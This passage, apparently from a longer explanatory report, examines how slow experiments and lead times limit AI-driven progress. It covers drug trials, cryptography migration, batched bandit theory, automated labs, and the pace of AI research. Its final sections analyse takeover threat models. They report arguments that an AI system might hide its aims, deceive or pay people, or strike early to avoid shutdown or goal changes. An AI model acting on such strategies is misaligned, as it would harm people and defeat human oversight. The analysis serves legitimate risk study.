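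People also die while treatments are being tested. About 300,000 Americans had died of COVID-19 by the time the FDA authorised Moderna's vaccine. Many of today's patients with pulmonary fibrosis, whose median survival is two to four years, will die before rentosertib can be approved. A faster trial would save some of them if the drug works, but the trial also protects patients from taking a drug that doesn't.

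### Replacing old cryptography

Computer security also has such waits. Replacing old cryptography takes years, even though a company can copy a corrected program around the world in seconds. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks, as Digg reported in *Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (2026). RSA is a method for encrypting messages and signing them digitally, and 1024 bits is an old key length. The US standards agency, NIST, had told federal agencies to stop creating signatures with such short keys after 2013. Almost 13 years later, enough of these keys were still in use for the weaknesses to matter.

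The hash function SHA-1, which computers use to check that a file hasn't changed, has lasted even longer. Researchers published a theoretical attack in 2005 and others carried out a practical one in 2017. NIST plans to retire the function completely by the end of 2030.

Replacing a method starts with finding every place that uses it. Both ends of a connection then have to support the new one, so a bank can't switch off the old method while its customers' card readers still depend on it. Some devices have the method built into their chips, which causes a physical delay because someone has to visit and replace them. Others could run new software tomorrow, but rules require a new safety certificate first.

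The same problem arises with quantum computers, which could eventually break today's RSA at any practical key length. NIST asked for replacements in 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024. In a draft plan that November, it proposed to allow the old methods until 2035. The cryptographer Michele Mosca uses a simple condition to judge whether such a schedule is too slow. Let x be the number of years for which data must stay secret, y the years needed to replace the old method, and z the years until someone can break it. There is a problem if

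x + y > z

Suppose a hospital must keep its records secret for 20 years, needs 8 years to change its systems, and faces an attacker who will be able to break its current encryption in 15. Records encrypted with the old method just before the change must stay secret until year 28, but an attacker who copied them could read them from year 15. Faster research by attackers can shorten the 15 years overnight without shortening the 8 years the hospital needs to change its systems.

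Where one company controls the software, y can be short. Google's Chrome browser began to use quantum-resistant encryption by default in 2024. By late 2025, this encryption protected more than half of the human web traffic passing through Cloudflare, a large internet company. Browsers update themselves, and most people never noticed the change. Card readers, factory controllers and satellites are rarely so easy to update, and many stay in service for ten years or more.

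## Ways around a slow environment

An agent in a slow environment can run many experiments at once, choose them better, simulate them, or turn to other work that gives quicker answers. People have disagreed since at least 2008 about how much time these methods save.

In 2008 the writer Kevin Kelly published *Thinkism*, an essay against the idea that a superhuman AI would transform the world within days. It quotes a scenario in which the AI works out how proteins fold in a few hours, orders custom proteins by email, and two days later receives a set that assembles itself into a tiny machine for building better machines. Kelly predicts that "not much" would happen the day after such an AI appeared. He argues that experiments on living things take days, months or years, and that nobody can hurry a cell's metabolism. Even physicists a thousand times smarter than today's, he says, would learn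 nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Kelly accepts that simulations can run fast, but people would still have to test them against the real thing, which runs at its own pace.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, lists four ways an AI could speed up experimentation: run each experiment faster, run it more efficiently, run many in parallel, and choose the most useful ones to begin with. A higher intelligence might need ten experiments where a lesser one needs a thousand. The reply supports this with a study in which about half the people recognised Napoleon in a picture containing only 168 bits of information. They could do so only because they had already seen other pictures of him, so the example shows how much old data can reduce the need for new data, not that little data is needed overall. Hot-air balloons are a better example, since ancient Egyptians had the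 materials to build them, yet the first recorded balloon flight with people aboard came in 1783.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Kelly hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and the reply accepts that people will need physical experiments to verify models. The open question is how much time each method saves.

### Fewer, larger rounds

The value of parallel trials depends on how many feedback rounds a learner needs. Statisticians study this with the multi-armed bandit problem, which takes its name from slot machines. A learner chooses repeatedly among several options, each of which pays a random reward with an unknown average. If μ* is the average of the best option and μₜ the average of the one chosen at turn t, the regret after T turns is

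R = Tμ* − (μ₁ + μ₂ + … + μ_T)

Regret is the reward the learner gives up by not choosing the best option every time. In the usual version, the learner sees each result before choosing again, while in the batched version the results arrive in only M groups.

Suppose a doctor has 1,000 patients and two treatments. One cures 60% of patients and the other 50%, but the doctor doesn't know which is which, and each result takes six months. Picking one treatment at random for everybody loses 50 cures on average. The doctor could instead give each treatment to 100 patients and then use the more successful one for the other 800. The test loses 10 cures, because 100 patients get the worse treatment. The worse treatment also has about an 8% chance of looking better by luck, which would lose another 80 cures, so the expected total loss is about 16 cures.

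Another round of testing helps only a little. The doctor could test 50 patients on each treatment, stop if one leads by at least eight cures, and otherwise test 100 more on each. This plan loses about 15 cures on average, but two times out of three the decision takes an extra six months. Waiting for every patient's result before treating the next would take 500 years.

Perchet, Rigollet and colleagues (2015), in *Batched bandit problems*, worked out how quickly the benefit of more rounds shrinks. For two options and M batches, the regret in the worst case grows roughly as

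T^(1/(2 − 2^(1 − M)))

With 10,000 patients, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the formula gives these values:

| Batches | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 |
| 2 | 464 |
| 3 | 193 |
| 4 | 136 |
| 5 | 116 |
| No limit | 100 |

Batch sizes also matter. In the best plan for three batches, the first covers about 200 patients and the second ends at about patient 2,700. Three equal batches do much worse, because 3,333 patients are treated before anyone looks at the results. Perchet and colleagues apply their method to a study that checked for sexually transmitted infections six months after an intervention. With well-chosen batches, the study would take a year and a half, while the standard algorithm UCB2 would use as many as 56 batches and take 28 years. In their simulations with normally distributed rewards and 10,000 to 40,000 trials, a five-batch plan outperformed UCB2, which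 used about 50 batches.

Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, extended this to any number of options. The number of batches needed for near-optimal worst-case regret grows only as the logarithm of the logarithm of the number of trials. By Perchet and colleagues' version of the formula, 10,000 trials need about three batches and a trillion need about five. In an experiment with three options and 50,000 trials, an algorithm using four batches did nearly as well as one that saw each result immediately. Gao and colleagues also show that choosing each batch's size as results come in is hardly better than fixing all the sizes beforehand.

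A stricter standard requires more batches. When one option is clearly better, a learner that sees every result can do far better than the worst case. To match it, the number of batches has to grow in proportion to log T, which is still only about 9 for 10,000 trials and 28 for a trillion. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (Esfandiari and colleagues, 2019) gives regret bounds for any number of batches in between.

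### What a delay costs

Some learners must make new choices before they see the results of earlier ones. A website, for example, must show the next advertisement before it has data on whether anyone clicked the last one. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) found that how much the delay harms learning depends on whether the environment stays the same in the meantime.

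If each option keeps the same average reward, a delay adds a roughly fixed amount to the regret, in proportion to the number of results outstanding. But rewards may also change in any way at all, for instance because an opponent controls them. The method for that case runs several copies of the learner in turn, so that each copy has its last result before it chooses again. With a delay of τ turns there are τ + 1 copies, and each learns from only a small part of the data. If a single learner without delay has regret of at most f(n) after n turns, the total is at most

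(τ + 1) · f(n/(τ + 1))

When f(n) is √n, a delay of 99 turns multiplies the bound by ten. Setting all constants to 1 gives these rough figures:

| Number of choices | No delay | Delay of 99, stable rewards | Delay of 99, rewards that can change in any way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 200 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 10,000 |

In a stable world the cost of the delay becomes negligible after enough choices. In a changing one it stays at a factor of ten. (These are guarantees for the worst case, and a real learner may do better.)

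The delay here is measured in choices rather than seconds. If a website shows ten advertisements a second and click data arrives after ten seconds, 100 results are outstanding. If the website chooses ten times as fast, 1,000 are outstanding, so it makes more choices without information on how the recent ones turned out.

### When one result has to come first

The bandit results assume that the learner knows all the options from the start. Researchers often don't have such a list, because they use the outcome of one experiment to decide what to try next. Parallel trials can still save rounds in that case, but they then require a lot of resources.

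Suppose a chemical process has six steps, each with ten possible settings, only one of which is right. A sensor shows how many consecutive steps, starting from the first, are set correctly. A chemist who adjusts one step per round needs six rounds of ten tests. To finish sooner, the chemist can use two rounds of 1,000 tests, trying every combination of settings for the first three steps and then every combination for the last three.

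| Rounds | Tests in total |
|---|---|
| 6 | 60 |
| 3 | 300 |
| 2 | 2,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 |

*Think Twice* describes a machine that runs 1,536 chemical tests at once. One machine could finish in two rounds, but finishing in one round would take 652 machines. If each round lasts a week, using one machine saves four weeks, and adding the other 651 saves one more week.

Running many tests at once helps only if someone can list the settings in advance. A chemist can't test variants of a molecule before an experiment has revealed it, and an engineer can't fix a prototype's faults before seeing it fail. In such cases, the only ways to save time are to learn more from each round or to shorten the rounds.

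### What automated laboratories save

In an automated laboratory, robots run experiments and software chooses the next ones. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *A generalized platform for artificial intelligence-powered autonomous enzyme engineering*, used one at the University of Illinois to improve two enzymes. Four rounds took four weeks, and the robots built and tested fewer than 500 variants of each enzyme. One enzyme became 26 times as active at neutral pH, and the other about 16 times as active in the reaction the team wanted. The later rounds combined mutations that had worked in earlier ones, so the rounds couldn't all have run at the same time. Faster decisions would have saved almost no time, since building and testing the variants took up nearly all of each week.

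OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks relied more on parallel trials. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) describes how GPT-5 designed more than 36,000 reaction mixtures for making a protein without living cells, in six rounds of about 6,000 each. This cut the cost of making the protein by 40% compared with the previous best result. Testing the mixtures one at a time, at one an hour, would take about four years.

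Neither project ran a second laboratory without AI for comparison. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed studies that did compare methods. Software that chose the experiments typically needed about a sixth as many as a reference method such as random sampling. An experienced chemist would need fewer experiments than random sampling, so the software's advantage over a chemist would be smaller. The time saved also depends on how many tests a laboratory can run at once. Cutting 24 tests to 4 would save 20 days in a laboratory that runs one test a day, but no time in one that can fit all 24 on a single plate.

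Some laboratories have shortened the experiment. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery*, Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025) made tiny semiconductor crystals in a thin tube. Earlier systems set the conditions, waited for the reaction to settle, and measured the product once. The new system changed the conditions continuously and took a reading every half second, collecting at least ten times as much data in the same period.

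Shrinking an experiment can also speed it up, as *Think Twice* suggests. A small molecule takes about eight minutes to diffuse across a millimetre of water but only five seconds to cross a tenth of a millimetre. But Kelly's point about metabolism still holds, because a human cell takes about a day to divide whether it's in a droplet or a flask. Biologists can switch to bacteria that divide every 20 minutes, or work without cells as OpenAI and Ginkgo did, but only if their question isn't about human cells.

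Speed is also worth little if the laboratory misreads its results. In 2023 an automated laboratory in Berkeley reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues re-examined the measurements the following year and concluded that none of the materials was new. About two-thirds were probably disordered forms of known compounds. The laboratory's software had misidentified products, and human experts took months to sort out the mistakes.

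### Models that replace some of the waiting

A simulation can rule out bad ideas before anyone tests them. Suppose 100 of 10,000 candidate molecules work, and a laboratory can test 50 a week. Picking at random, it finds one that works every two weeks on average. If a model selects 80 of the good molecules and 198 of the bad ones, about 29% of its choices work, so the laboratory finds about 14 a week, 29 times as many as random picking would. But the first success comes only about two and a half times sooner, because each test still takes a week.

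Protein folding, the first problem in the scenario that Kelly mocked, shows how good such models can become. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins about as accurately as laboratory measurements. Measuring one shape can take months or years, while predicting it usually takes minutes or hours. By 2022 DeepMind had published predictions for more than 200 million proteins, compared with roughly 200,000 structures that experimenters had collected in half a century.

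AlphaFold depended on slow experimental work, both to build the model and to check it. It was trained on about 170,000 measured structures from a public archive founded in 1971, and the contest that established its accuracy used proteins whose shapes experimenters had measured but not yet published. Its predictions still need checking. Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared them with new measurements and found substantial errors in about a tenth of the parts with the highest confidence scores. Even when the predicted shape is correct, most of a drug's development remains, because the shape doesn't show whether blocking the protein will help a patient.

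Hurricane forecasts differ because the wait is for the storm itself. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are on average as good as the two-day forecasts of earlier models. A mayor who needs a certain accuracy before ordering an evacuation can therefore order it a day sooner. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Michael Lowry (2026) reported that the model had predicted storms' paths better than the US National Hurricane Center's official forecasts up to 6 September 2026, by up to 30% at five days.

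This model also learned from a record that includes nearly 5,000 tropical cyclones from 45 years. Developers can leave some past years out of a model's training and test it on them, so they don't have to wait for new storms after each change. But they can only test it on the kinds of storm that occurred in those years. The Atlantic produces about 14 named storms in an average year, so it could take many seasons to find out how well a model handles a rare type.

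Both models replaced waiting because other people had already waited and recorded what happened. Nobody has a comparable archive of how patients respond to a molecule invented last month. GPT-6.1-sol had an even better basis for the lessons it prepared for Jev between games, since a paused copy of a game simulates it perfectly. A simulator of a human body or an economy has to be built from observations, and its errors may show up only when someone experiments on the real system.

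### Work that gives quick answers

An agent can also choose work that involves little waiting. A mathematician doesn't have to wait for cells to grow or building permits to be approved, and a computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean.

Mathematics moved very fast in 2026. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced in four pages on his website that, working with Claude, he had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 question about prime numbers. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) recounts that he published the proof itself, 17 million lines of Lean code, the same day.

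Checking old proofs has sped up as well. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how dozens of AI agents under one researcher wrote a complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. A human project with a similar aim had begun in 2024 with five years of funding. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), Axiom Math reports that its agents took 24 days to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a proof of about 15,000 pages. The agents also found errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

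Quick answers also make a high failure rate easier to accept. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems, which Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) examined in *On mass-produced math*. The model had made progress on roughly 9% of the 4,000 or so problems it tried. About 8% of the drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 reached the market, a similar rate. But a drug can take years to fail, while each of OpenAI's results took about three hours of computing, at a cost that Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Before this wave, Quanta Magazine (2026) reported, 111 problems changed from "open" to "solved" in the 20 months up to August 2025 on Thomas Bloom's list of questions left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Some of those solutions were years old and had gone unnoticed.

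People still slow down part of the work. Of the 372 results, 42% came with a complete formal proof. Four days after the release, when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. By then, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the results. He expects some uses to follow once mathematicians understand the new ideas, unless people leave the understanding to AI as well.

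Computer networks also respond quickly, usually within seconds of a command. The UK AI Security Institute tests AI systems on simulated company networks. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026) reports that both models compromised the institute's hardest network without help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. In April, the best model had only just beaten a small, weakly defended network. The new tests had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. A company with people watching its network would be harder to attack, but the attacker would still get quick responses.

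### Quick to answer or easy to check

Results in mathematics and network tests are also easy to check. A proof passes the checker or fails, and an intruder gains control of a machine or doesn't. AI may have succeeded in both areas for this reason, with speed playing only a small part.

These two properties often occur together, but not always:

| | Answer within a day | Answer after months or years |
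|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | formal proofs, simulated networks, speed records for software | survival in a drug trial |
| Hard to check | essays, research proposals | school reforms, company strategies |

Survival in a trial is about as easy to check as anything in medicine, yet AI has done little to shorten the wait for it. This is evidence that speed matters separately from how easy a result is to check. Speed is probably not enough on its own, because a model can write a thousand essays in an hour and still have no reliable way to tell which is best.

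AI has done very well at predicting protein shapes and hurricane tracks, even though new data on both arrive slowly. The predictions are easy to check, and the models had decades of records to learn from. Ease of checking therefore seems to matter in all the successful cases, while quick answers matter mainly when an agent has to learn from new trials. In a year, a system can learn from about half a million consecutive trials if each takes a minute, but only two if each takes six months.

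In *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR compared public discoveries in several fields up to August. Reports of software vulnerabilities had risen sharply. OpenSSL, a program that encrypts internet traffic, had 6 in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up too. But METR found no clear acceleration in seven measures of algorithmic efficiency, even though most are quick and easy to check. One is a contest to train a small image classifier as fast as possible, where a run takes about two seconds. An AI system set the latest accepted record, but the improvement was not unusually large for the contest.

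If quick answers and easy checking were sufficient, these contests should have been among the first areas to see rapid progress. METR suggests that people may have spent far more on finding vulnerabilities, some problems may suit language models better, or AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret. The last explanation is especially plausible for methods of training AI, which are valuable to competitors. The comparison was also made before October's wave of results in mathematics.

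Success in a quick field doesn't always carry over to the world outside it. According to figures from the security company VulnCheck, quoted by METR, the number of known vulnerabilities grew by 45% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, but the number that attackers were known to have used grew by only 10%. The gap may partly close, because attacks often come months or years after a flaw becomes public.

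## What slow environments mean for a rapid AI takeover

An AI system that tried to take control from people could do some of the work quickly, such as breaking into computers, where an attacker quickly learns whether each step worked, as the tests on simulated company networks showed. But to take power and keep it, the system would also need machines, energy, and either people's cooperation or robots that could replace them. Those take months or years to get, which could give people time to notice the attempt and stop it.

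*Why They Disagree* (2025), a study that breaks down opinions about AI risk into chains of reasoning, found a version of this argument among two of its speakers. They held that advanced AI needs specialised computing centres that take years to build, so it can't spread quickly, and society has time to observe, debate and respond. Ten speakers gave a different reason not to worry, saying they saw no path to superintelligence in the near future. The argument from slow surroundings could be right even if AI became far more capable than people.

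*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) supports the argument with a simulation in which agents search for useful actions. On an easy version of the task, a superintelligent agent needed 12 steps and was only 1.8 times as fast as an ordinary one. On a version with many more useless possibilities, it needed 13 steps and was 7.5 times as fast, because the ordinary agent wasted so much time. Great intelligence can therefore give a large lead without making the task short. If each of the 13 steps were an experiment that took a week, the superintelligent agent would still need three months. Anyone who expects a takeover within days has to explain how the system would finish its experiments and obtain any official approvals in that time.

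### Sokolsky's thirty years

Eliezer Yudkowsky described a very rapid takeover in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022). In his scenario, an AI system with internet access gets commercial suppliers and an unwitting helper to make the first piece of a new technology. It uses that piece to build much more powerful machinery, then strikes everywhere at once, before people know they have an enemy. He calls this a lower bound, meaning that he expects a sufficiently capable system to do at least this well.

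The following week, Sokolsky (2022), in *Contra EY*, objected that such a system would have to get several new technologies right without trial and error. Human inventors have never managed that, and until the system had its own robots, it would need people to carry out its experiments. Sokolsky predicted that it would take at least 30 years of effort before the system stopped needing human supply chains. Even a pencil depends on loggers, miners, railways and ships, and on tens of millions of people who keep them running. A system that removed those people too early would soon lose its electricity and spare parts.

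The 30 years come from the history of technology. Sokolsky set aside famously quick projects, such as an American jet fighter that Lockheed designed and built in 143 days, because the engineers relied on decades of earlier work. He looked instead at technologies that were new at the time:

| Technology | Start | End | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | the Wright brothers begin work | mass production | 27 |
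| Submarine | proof of concept in 1800 | a submarine that could sink a warship | 63 |
| Atomic bomb | Einstein's paper on relativity | Hiroshima | 40 |
| mRNA vaccine | first synthesis in 1984 | mass production | 36 |
| LED lighting | experimental device | commercial use | at least 30 |
| Digital photography | early versions | better and cheaper than film | about 30 |

The median is 33 years, but it depends heavily on the start and end points chosen. The figure for the atomic bomb is 40 years, but less than seven passed between the discovery of nuclear fission in December 1938, which made a bomb possible, and the first test in July 1945. One commenter noted that about 200,000 aircraft served in the First World War, only 15 years after the first flight. Others pointed out that hardly anyone worked on submarines for much of the 63 years attributed to them, and asked how much of the 36 years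 for mRNA vaccines had passed before anybody had a use for them.

These gaps measure how long people took, including years without money or interest, so they don't measure the critical path. The cases make it plausible that a technology that needs new kinds of equipment will take years, but they can't show that 30 years is a minimum.

The 30 years could also begin before a dangerous AI system appears. Several commenters expected people to have automated many factories by then for ordinary commercial reasons. Sokolsky assumed that human-level AI would arrive around 2040. The robots he described in 2022 followed pre-programmed routes and could run for 90 minutes, but in 2025 companies built about 16,000 humanoid robots. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the speaker talking with Ajeya Cotra expects 10 to 20 years between a working humanoid prototype and 100 million or a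 billion affordable robots. That is still a long time, but it is one to two thirds of Sokolsky's figure.

His case is stronger on factories. He quotes a commenter, anonymousaisafety, who explains why a system couldn't simply hack a factory and have it build robots. Even a highly automated factory makes a fixed set of products, and someone has to alter the machines before it can make anything else. People also usually bring in the materials and move unfinished work between production lines. An intruder who controlled the factory's computers could therefore stop production but couldn't start making robots.

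### How a plan might avoid the waits

Yudkowsky's scenario has very few slow steps, because nearly all the work is design done on a computer and the physical part is a few deliveries. Its success depends on how well the system could predict what its designs would do. Anonymousaisafety doubts the predictions would be good enough, because more accurate simulations of physical systems take longer to run. One AI tool cut an engineering calculation from three hours to three seconds, but with 94% accuracy, so an engineer would still run the slow version before sending a design to a factory that needs weeks to make it.

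Another commenter answered that a system doesn't have to solve every problem, because it can avoid parts whose behaviour is hard to predict and prepare backups for the rest. Suppose a design needs ten parts to work, and each has a 94% chance of working. The design then has only a 54% chance of working. If each part has an equally reliable, independent backup, that chance rises to 96%. But a mistake in the system's understanding of physics or biology could make a part and its backup fail together, and only an experiment would reveal the mistake.

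A system could also work through people and existing industry. Some of Sokolsky's commenters think it could persuade, pay or deceive enough people to get whatever it needed, or buy robots from the companies that make them. One expected a system with human cooperation to do research and development much faster than people do. Using existing workers and industry would remove the need to build a robot workforce first, which is the slowest part of Sokolsky's timeline, but the system would still face the lead times of the industry it used.

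Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a third possibility, in which the system hides its abilities and aims while it prepares, and acts openly only once people can no longer stop it. Sokolsky's own forecast is similar. He expects a system to spend decades persuading people to let it run their supply chains, supposedly to raise living standards, and to turn on them when it no longer needs them. A 30-year wait gives people little protection if they spend it helping the system. But secrecy can also slow a system down, because it has to disguise its experiments or do without some of them.

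Dependence on people may not deter a system that expects them to shut it down or change its goals. A commenter argued that such a system would destroy the supply chain even if it would probably fail, because being corrected would mean certain failure. If it thinks it has a 5% chance of surviving without people, and no chance of getting what it wants if it waits, it gains by acting early. Others replied that a system that can't maintain its own data centres would have no chance, or that it might accept a partial change of goals as a compromise. Sokolsky's 30 years apply only to a system that wants to survive its attack. A system that didn't care about surviving could do terrible damage much sooner, though it would never hold power.

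The last reply is that slow surroundings would delay the defenders at least as much as the system they were trying to stop. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine the history of the past century happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. If technology speeds up tenfold and people do not, it is much as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Laws, elections and committees also keep to fixed schedules.

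### Takeoff speed is relative

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines takeoff as the rise from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. He distinguishes three speeds by how much people can do in the meantime. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, long enough for governments to try out policies, train experts and replace measures that fail. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days. People may not notice anything unusual before it is over, so only preparations made beforehand can help. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, so people can react but have little time to test new arrangements.

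The same takeoff can be fast for one institution and slow for another. A three-month takeoff would be much too short for passing a European law, which takes around 18 months even when it goes smoothly. American officials rescued Silicon Valley Bank's depositors in a weekend, and at that speed they could act dozens of times in three months.

A takeoff is also different from a takeover, because a system could become extremely capable in a laboratory long before it controlled anything outside. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that this possibility worries some people more than a rapid change that everyone can see. Slow adoption of new AI systems by companies and governments gives people more time but less warning, because outsiders have little idea what the newest systems can do until their developer decides to release them.

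### The pace of AI research

The speed of AI research depends partly on how long experiments take. A researcher can test many ideas on a small model and see the result in hours or days, but the benefits of some methods appear only in large models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) cites outside estimates that the biggest training runs take three to four months. A company that had to learn from one such run before starting the next could complete only three or four a year, even if its researchers thought instantly.

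Better research can shorten a training run, however, which isn't true of a year-long drug treatment. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls about threefold each year. A year from now, a model that takes four months to train today would take about six weeks on the same chips. In practice companies have mostly used such savings to train better models. According to Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, the forecasters behind that scenario use the same trend to answer the objection that computing power will limit AI research. They argue that smarter researchers would get more out of the chips they have, and that about half of the gains since 2020 have come from better algorithms.

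Other inputs could still run short. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labour, computing power for experiments, computing power for training, and data. Progress could also slow down because the next improvement is harder to find. Suppose that every doubling of software efficiency doubles the amount of research AI systems can do, while the next doubling requires f times as much research. Each doubling then takes f/2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes six months, the next ones take:

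| f | Second doubling | Third doubling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.5 months | 3.4 months | progress accelerates |
| 2 | 6 months | 6 months | progress stays steady |
| 3 | 9 months | 13.5 months | progress slows down |

In the first row, any number of doublings would take no more than two years in total. But if each doubling required a full three-month training run, the pace would settle at four doublings a year, which is still extremely fast.

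*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between fell by about 14% a year instead of 2%.

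This is good evidence that pretraining at OpenAI improved much faster in 2026 than before. It doesn't mean that AI became more capable seven times as fast, or that researchers now wait a seventh as long for their experiments. The measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). That omission is large, given that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although almost three years separate them (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI tested the models on a small amount of text and changed how it splits text into tokens along the way.

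The cause of the change is also uncertain. gw thinks OpenAI was mostly catching up. The company had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March 2026 that combined two years of human research. Broader measures of capability show no such break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens.

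METR's evidence on Anthropic bears more directly on whether AI speeds up its own development. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of this acceleration but lacked decisive evidence. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) notes that the growth of Anthropic's training compute did not speed up, so extra research labour evidently helps even without faster growth in chips. Davidson adds that the data don't rule out that a shortage of computing power will cap progress at several times today's pace.

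Anthropic's faster progress may also have a more ordinary explanation. The blogger nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused that. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reasoning models a year later.

Hardware sets a further limit, because a company can't run a system that needs more computing power than it has. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models this limit by assuming that power, cooling and data centres expand only as fast as they can be built. In its illustrative example, available computing power grows at a continuous rate of 0.25 a year, so a system that needed four times as much as exists would have to wait about five and a half years. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing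 power for running models has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year, which would reduce the wait to 18 months.

### What each forecast treats as slow

People who disagree about the timing of a takeover often have different slow steps in mind. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They distinguish inventing a method, turning it into a product and getting people to use it, and the last is the slowest because organisations have to change how they work. A power-seeking AI system wouldn't have to wait for every hospital to adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that a system has to prove itself in less important work before anyone gives it much power. That is reassuring only if this trial period would reveal a system that was behaving well to gain trust.

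In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI could improve itself explosively. The slowest step in his account is finding the next improvement. He and Sokolsky both cite research on computer chips, where maintaining the same rate of progress took 18 times as much research effort as in 1971. In terms of the table above, they expect a high f. The chip figures show that ideas get harder to find, but AI software could have a different f, and AI systems could supply far more than 18 times the effort.

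MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would speed up the most, while fields such as drug development would have to wait for slow or expensive experiments. Human decisions would be the slowest step in society's response.

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the boldest of the detailed forecasts, is a month-by-month story in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. The slow step at that stage is AI research, which requires experiments and training runs. In the ending where AI takes over, the system is already far smarter than people by the end of 2027 but doesn't act against them until 2030. In between, it builds up a robot economy with help from governments afraid of falling behind. Even in this rapid scenario, the AI waits more than two years for machines to be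 built.

The same group has revised its forecasts several times. When the scenario appeared, 2027 was the forecasters' most likely single year, but their median dates were later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace, which would put the takeoff between late 2027 and mid-2029. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

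In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI would probably become able to replace all of a company's AI researchers in 2027. They made the forecast in November, after METR's report on Anthropic, and gave a 35–65% chance that AI could automate all white-collar work before 2028. These dates depend heavily on how one reads a single year of data, and they don't cover how long robots or power plants will take to build.

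*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports an even earlier date from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks a takeover could happen within 6 to 12 months. No estimate of robot production is high enough for machines to replace human workers that quickly, so a takeover this soon would have to rely on existing equipment and human labour, at least at first.

| Position | Expected pace | Slowest step |
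|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapoor | decades for large economic effects | adoption by people and organisations |
| Thorstad | no explosive self-improvement | finding the next idea |
| Sokolsky | at least 30 years until AI can do without people | building a robot-run supply chain |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | a century of progress in under a decade | physical experiments, and human decisions |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | far superhuman AI in 2027, takeover in 2030 | AI research, then robot production |

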